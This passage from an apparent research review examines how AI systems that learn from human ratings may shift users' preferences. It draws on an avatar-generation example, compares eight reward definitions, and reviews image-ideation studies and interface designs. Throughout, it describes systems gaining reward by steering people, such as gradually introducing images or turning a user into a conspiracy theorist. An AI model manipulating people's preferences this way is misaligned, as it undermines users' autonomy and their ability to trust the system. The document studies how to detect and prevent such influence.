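| Five stern men | **30** | 30 | 30 |
| Polished man, then four young women | 8 | **40** | 41 |
| Five young women | 5 | 37 | **45** |

If each image is scored by the designer's preference at the time, the system gains by introducing the change gently, with a polished man. Scoring every image by the designer's final preference removes any reason to be gentle, because the first image of a young woman then scores 9, even though the designer would have rated it 1 at the time.

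Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods make this choice implicitly. Recommender systems that learn from clicks roughly use the preference at each moment. Training a system on a reward model learned beforehand can amount to using the initial preference. Standard RLHF for language models resembles using the final preference, because people judge a response after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. The researchers stress that these matches depend on simplifications.

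They compare eight definitions of what an aligned system should optimise when preferences can change. The table applies each definition to the avatar example, assuming that "doing nothing" means showing stern men, which leaves the designer's preference unchanged.

| Notion | What it optimises | Choice in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Preference at each moment | Polished man, then young women | Rewards changing people so that they give higher ratings |
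| Final reward | Preference at the end | Young women | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Preference at the start | Stern men | Can lock people into old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Preferences the person would have had without the system | Stern men | Rules out helping people improve on those preferences, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Preference at each moment, but only if preferences develop as they would without the system | Stern men | Often allows little beyond doing nothing |
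| Myopic reward | The next step only | Stern men | Can favour clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One preference that the developer considers correct | Depends on the developer | Somebody has to decide which preference is correct |
| ParetoUD | Results at least as good as doing nothing under every preference the person could come to have | Stern men | Often allows only doing nothing |

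An AI assistant that judges outcomes by the user's initial preference can still have a reason to influence the user, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the example, a character named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, so the assistant encourages him to become one. He then hates being a poet, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still judges his life by his original ambition.

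ParetoUD (Pareto-unambiguous desirability) allows influence, but only if the result is no worse than doing nothing under any preference the person could reach. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that cannot be improved under one preference without making it worse under another. In the avatar example, including even one young woman lowers the total under the original preference, so only the five stern men pass. Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that the rule would probably often recommend inaction in real situations.

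Under five of the eight notions, the system would therefore show only stern men, even if the designer would later be delighted with a picture of a young woman. The other three allow the change in her preferences but include no check on whether it is good for the designer. Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers have to choose between being very cautious and deciding which kinds of influence are acceptable.

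Nobody can make that choice from the numbers alone. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He hates the idea beforehand, but afterwards he wants the system to keep showing him conspiracy theories. In another, an AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise, which she dislikes while tired but wants once she has more energy. The two examples have the same mathematical structure, but many people would approve of helping Diana and object to changing Bob. The avatar ratings are just as ambiguous, since they could come from a designer who settled for a generic portrait or from one who found a better idea.

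### Why people may want surprising images

People often use image generators because they do not yet know what they want. A system that never showed them anything unexpected would avoid steering them, but it would not be much use for finding ideas.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes people who learn more about what they want from people whose values really change. Later preferences are better informed only in the first case. If the avatar designer would have rated the young woman 9 from the start, all three ways of scoring favour showing the young woman. They conflict only if the designer's original rating would have been low. If the designer has chosen only between men, those choices don't show whether that rating would have been high or low, and the system risks five points by trying one young woman instead of another stern man.

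Two studies from 2025 tested systems that offer more varied ideas to people making images. Wen, Phung and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs. Fixation*, compared their system, HAICo, with ChatGPT. Each of the 24 participants used both to make posters on themes such as spending less time on phones. HAICo first suggests ideas from distant subjects such as mythology and internet culture. Users pick or edit an idea, generate an image from it and refine the image in a separate mode.

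Participants explored an average of 2.9 distinct ideas with HAICo, compared with 2.0 with ChatGPT. Raters who did not know which system had produced each poster scored the HAICo posters higher for novelty (3.22 against 2.41 out of 5), and each participant's HAICo posters also varied more. The two systems' posters did not differ significantly in how useful they were for promoting their message. Nine participants were surprised by the ideas, and one said, "I would never have thought of it in that direction".

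Two participants felt they had less control with HAICo because the system had supplied the main idea, while two others felt they had more because it gave them structured options. Five said ChatGPT was still useful when they already had a clear idea of what they wanted.

In *Expandora*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested a system that suggests variations on a user's prompt and lets the user set how novel they should be. Eight people with design experience used it and ChatGPT to explore ideas for mascots. In 25 minutes, they tried an average of 31 prompts with Expandora and 14 with ChatGPT. Their Expandora prompts were more varied, and they were more satisfied with the results (6.1 against 5.3 out of 7).

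But Expandora did not score significantly higher for creativity support, and participants were no less likely to say the system had fixed their attention on particular ideas. With only eight people, the study could easily have missed moderate differences. Some participants kept exploring without settling on a final idea, and they found it harder to tell Expandora exactly which direction they wanted.

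Both studies show that varied suggestions can help people try more ideas, and HAICo's suggestions also led to more original posters. Neither study measured whether people's preferences changed, because participants did not judge the same images before and after seeing the suggestions.

### What separates discovery from steering

The avatar participant whose preference moved towards women and then back to men is a useful test case for a criterion of manipulation. Counting every temporary interest as manipulation would make exploration almost impossible, but accepting any change the user does not complain about would allow what the system did to Bob.

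In a theoretical paper without experiments, Kanwal and Tran propose that a person looking back from the end of an interaction should endorse what happened. In the avatar example, both the five stern men and the five young women would pass this test, because each sequence leaves the designer with a preference under which no other sequence would have been better. Endorsement therefore cannot decide between them, since the system has also influenced the person who gives it.

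The answer also depends on when someone asks. The participant who returned to male avatars might have approved of the female ones while interested in them and considered them a detour later. Even regret would be hard to interpret, because a user might regret spending ten comparisons on women without feeling manipulated. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its rules for judging whether AI chats have distorted people's values, separating regret about an action from regret about a value adopted from the AI.

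When a new preference lasts, that is better evidence that the user's preference changed than that the user welcomed the change. The returning participant's new interest did not last, but a short-lived interest may be a normal part of exploring. Bob's new preference does last, partly because the system keeps showing him conspiracy theories. A fair test of whether a preference lasts would have to come after the system stopped showing the images that caused the change.

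Kanwal and Tran also suggest limiting how far preferences can move from where they would have been under a baseline policy. Suppose a user's chance of choosing a man falls from 80% to 50% for ten comparisons and then recovers. If the baseline stays at 80%, the total distance from the baseline is 10 × 30, or 300 percentage points. If the change lasts 30 comparisons, the total is 900. A limit of 500 would allow the shorter change and forbid the longer one, regardless of which the user welcomed. They also describe a limit on the speed of change, but their formula caps the distance from the baseline at each moment, so it would still permit a sudden shift up to that cap.

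Awareness of an unwanted influence helps people resist it but does not make it acceptable. The returning participant noticed that seeing women had changed their preference, but did not say in the comment whether they were pleased. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that people can be manipulated even when they know it is happening and how it works. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) focuses instead on whether the influence engages a person's capacity for reflective choice. Labelling an image as a departure from the user's request would engage that capacity better than showing it without explanation.

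Both papers also consider what people want to happen to their own preferences. Someone who asks for surprising ideas has agreed to a kind of influence that someone recreating a street from their childhood has not. Users can express this wish in a simple way through Expandora's novelty setting, although choosing high novelty is not consent to every later change. Carroll and colleagues list as a limitation that their model cannot directly represent such wishes.

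The ability to go back fits the test case best, because the participant could return to men whatever the reason for the change. Kanwal and Tran also recommend keeping a person's options open when a system is uncertain about what she wants. With this criterion, a developer does not have to decide which preference is correct. Its weakness is that someone whose preference has changed completely, as Bob's did, may never want to go back. It therefore works better alongside a later check, when the system is no longer choosing what the person sees.

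### Interface choices

A "neither" option would help users who dislike both faces, as some did in the avatar study. It differs from a tie, which could also mean that both faces are equally good. A system could count "neither" as evidence against both images without recording a preference between them. Ou and colleagues recommend an "I don't know" answer but did not test its effect. Expandora lets users remove a suggestion they dislike and replaces it with a dissimilar one, but Choi and colleagues did not test this feature separately. A "neither" option for pairs of generated images seems to be untested.

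Several avatar users suggested keeping the chosen image on screen. Pick-a-Pic and the pairwise system built by Ou and colleagues did this, but neither study compared this design with one that removed the chosen image. Keeping it would prevent the contradictory answers that rejected faces can cause, but choosing the same face repeatedly could strengthen an early preference. A developer could test for this effect by randomly giving some users the option to set the chosen image aside for a few rounds.

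If the system marked exploratory images, users would know that it was trying something different, and a designer could reject a surprising face without worrying that the system had misunderstood her. The closest evidence comes from HAICo, which does not label individual images as exploratory but lets users switch between modes for exploring ideas and refining an image. Wen and colleagues compared the whole system with ChatGPT, so they cannot say how much the separate modes contributed. Labels could also change which images people choose, because some people may favour an image just for being new.

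A system could also ask whether the user's goal has changed, though this is only a suggestion so far and the wording would matter. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes experiments that varied the question put to people comparing paths for a vehicle. One version asked which path they preferred, and another asked which they preferred "to start with". The researchers found that rewording the question could significantly shift answers in a direction they had not intended. Asking "Has your goal changed?" right after a surprising image might similarly suggest that it should have. Showing an earlier pair of images again would be less leading, and asking at random times would show how often people report a change when nothing unusual has appeared.

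Saving earlier branches has more support from users. Expandora displays a session as a branching map, and one participant said this helped them find points to revisit. Nine HAICo users said that ChatGPT's single thread made earlier ideas hard to track, while HAICo let them develop several ideas in separate tabs. Both studies tested these features only as part of a larger system.

A system that learns from choices would need to save the answers that led to each branch as well as the pictures. Otherwise, if the avatar designer went back to a picture of an older man, the system might suggest young women again.
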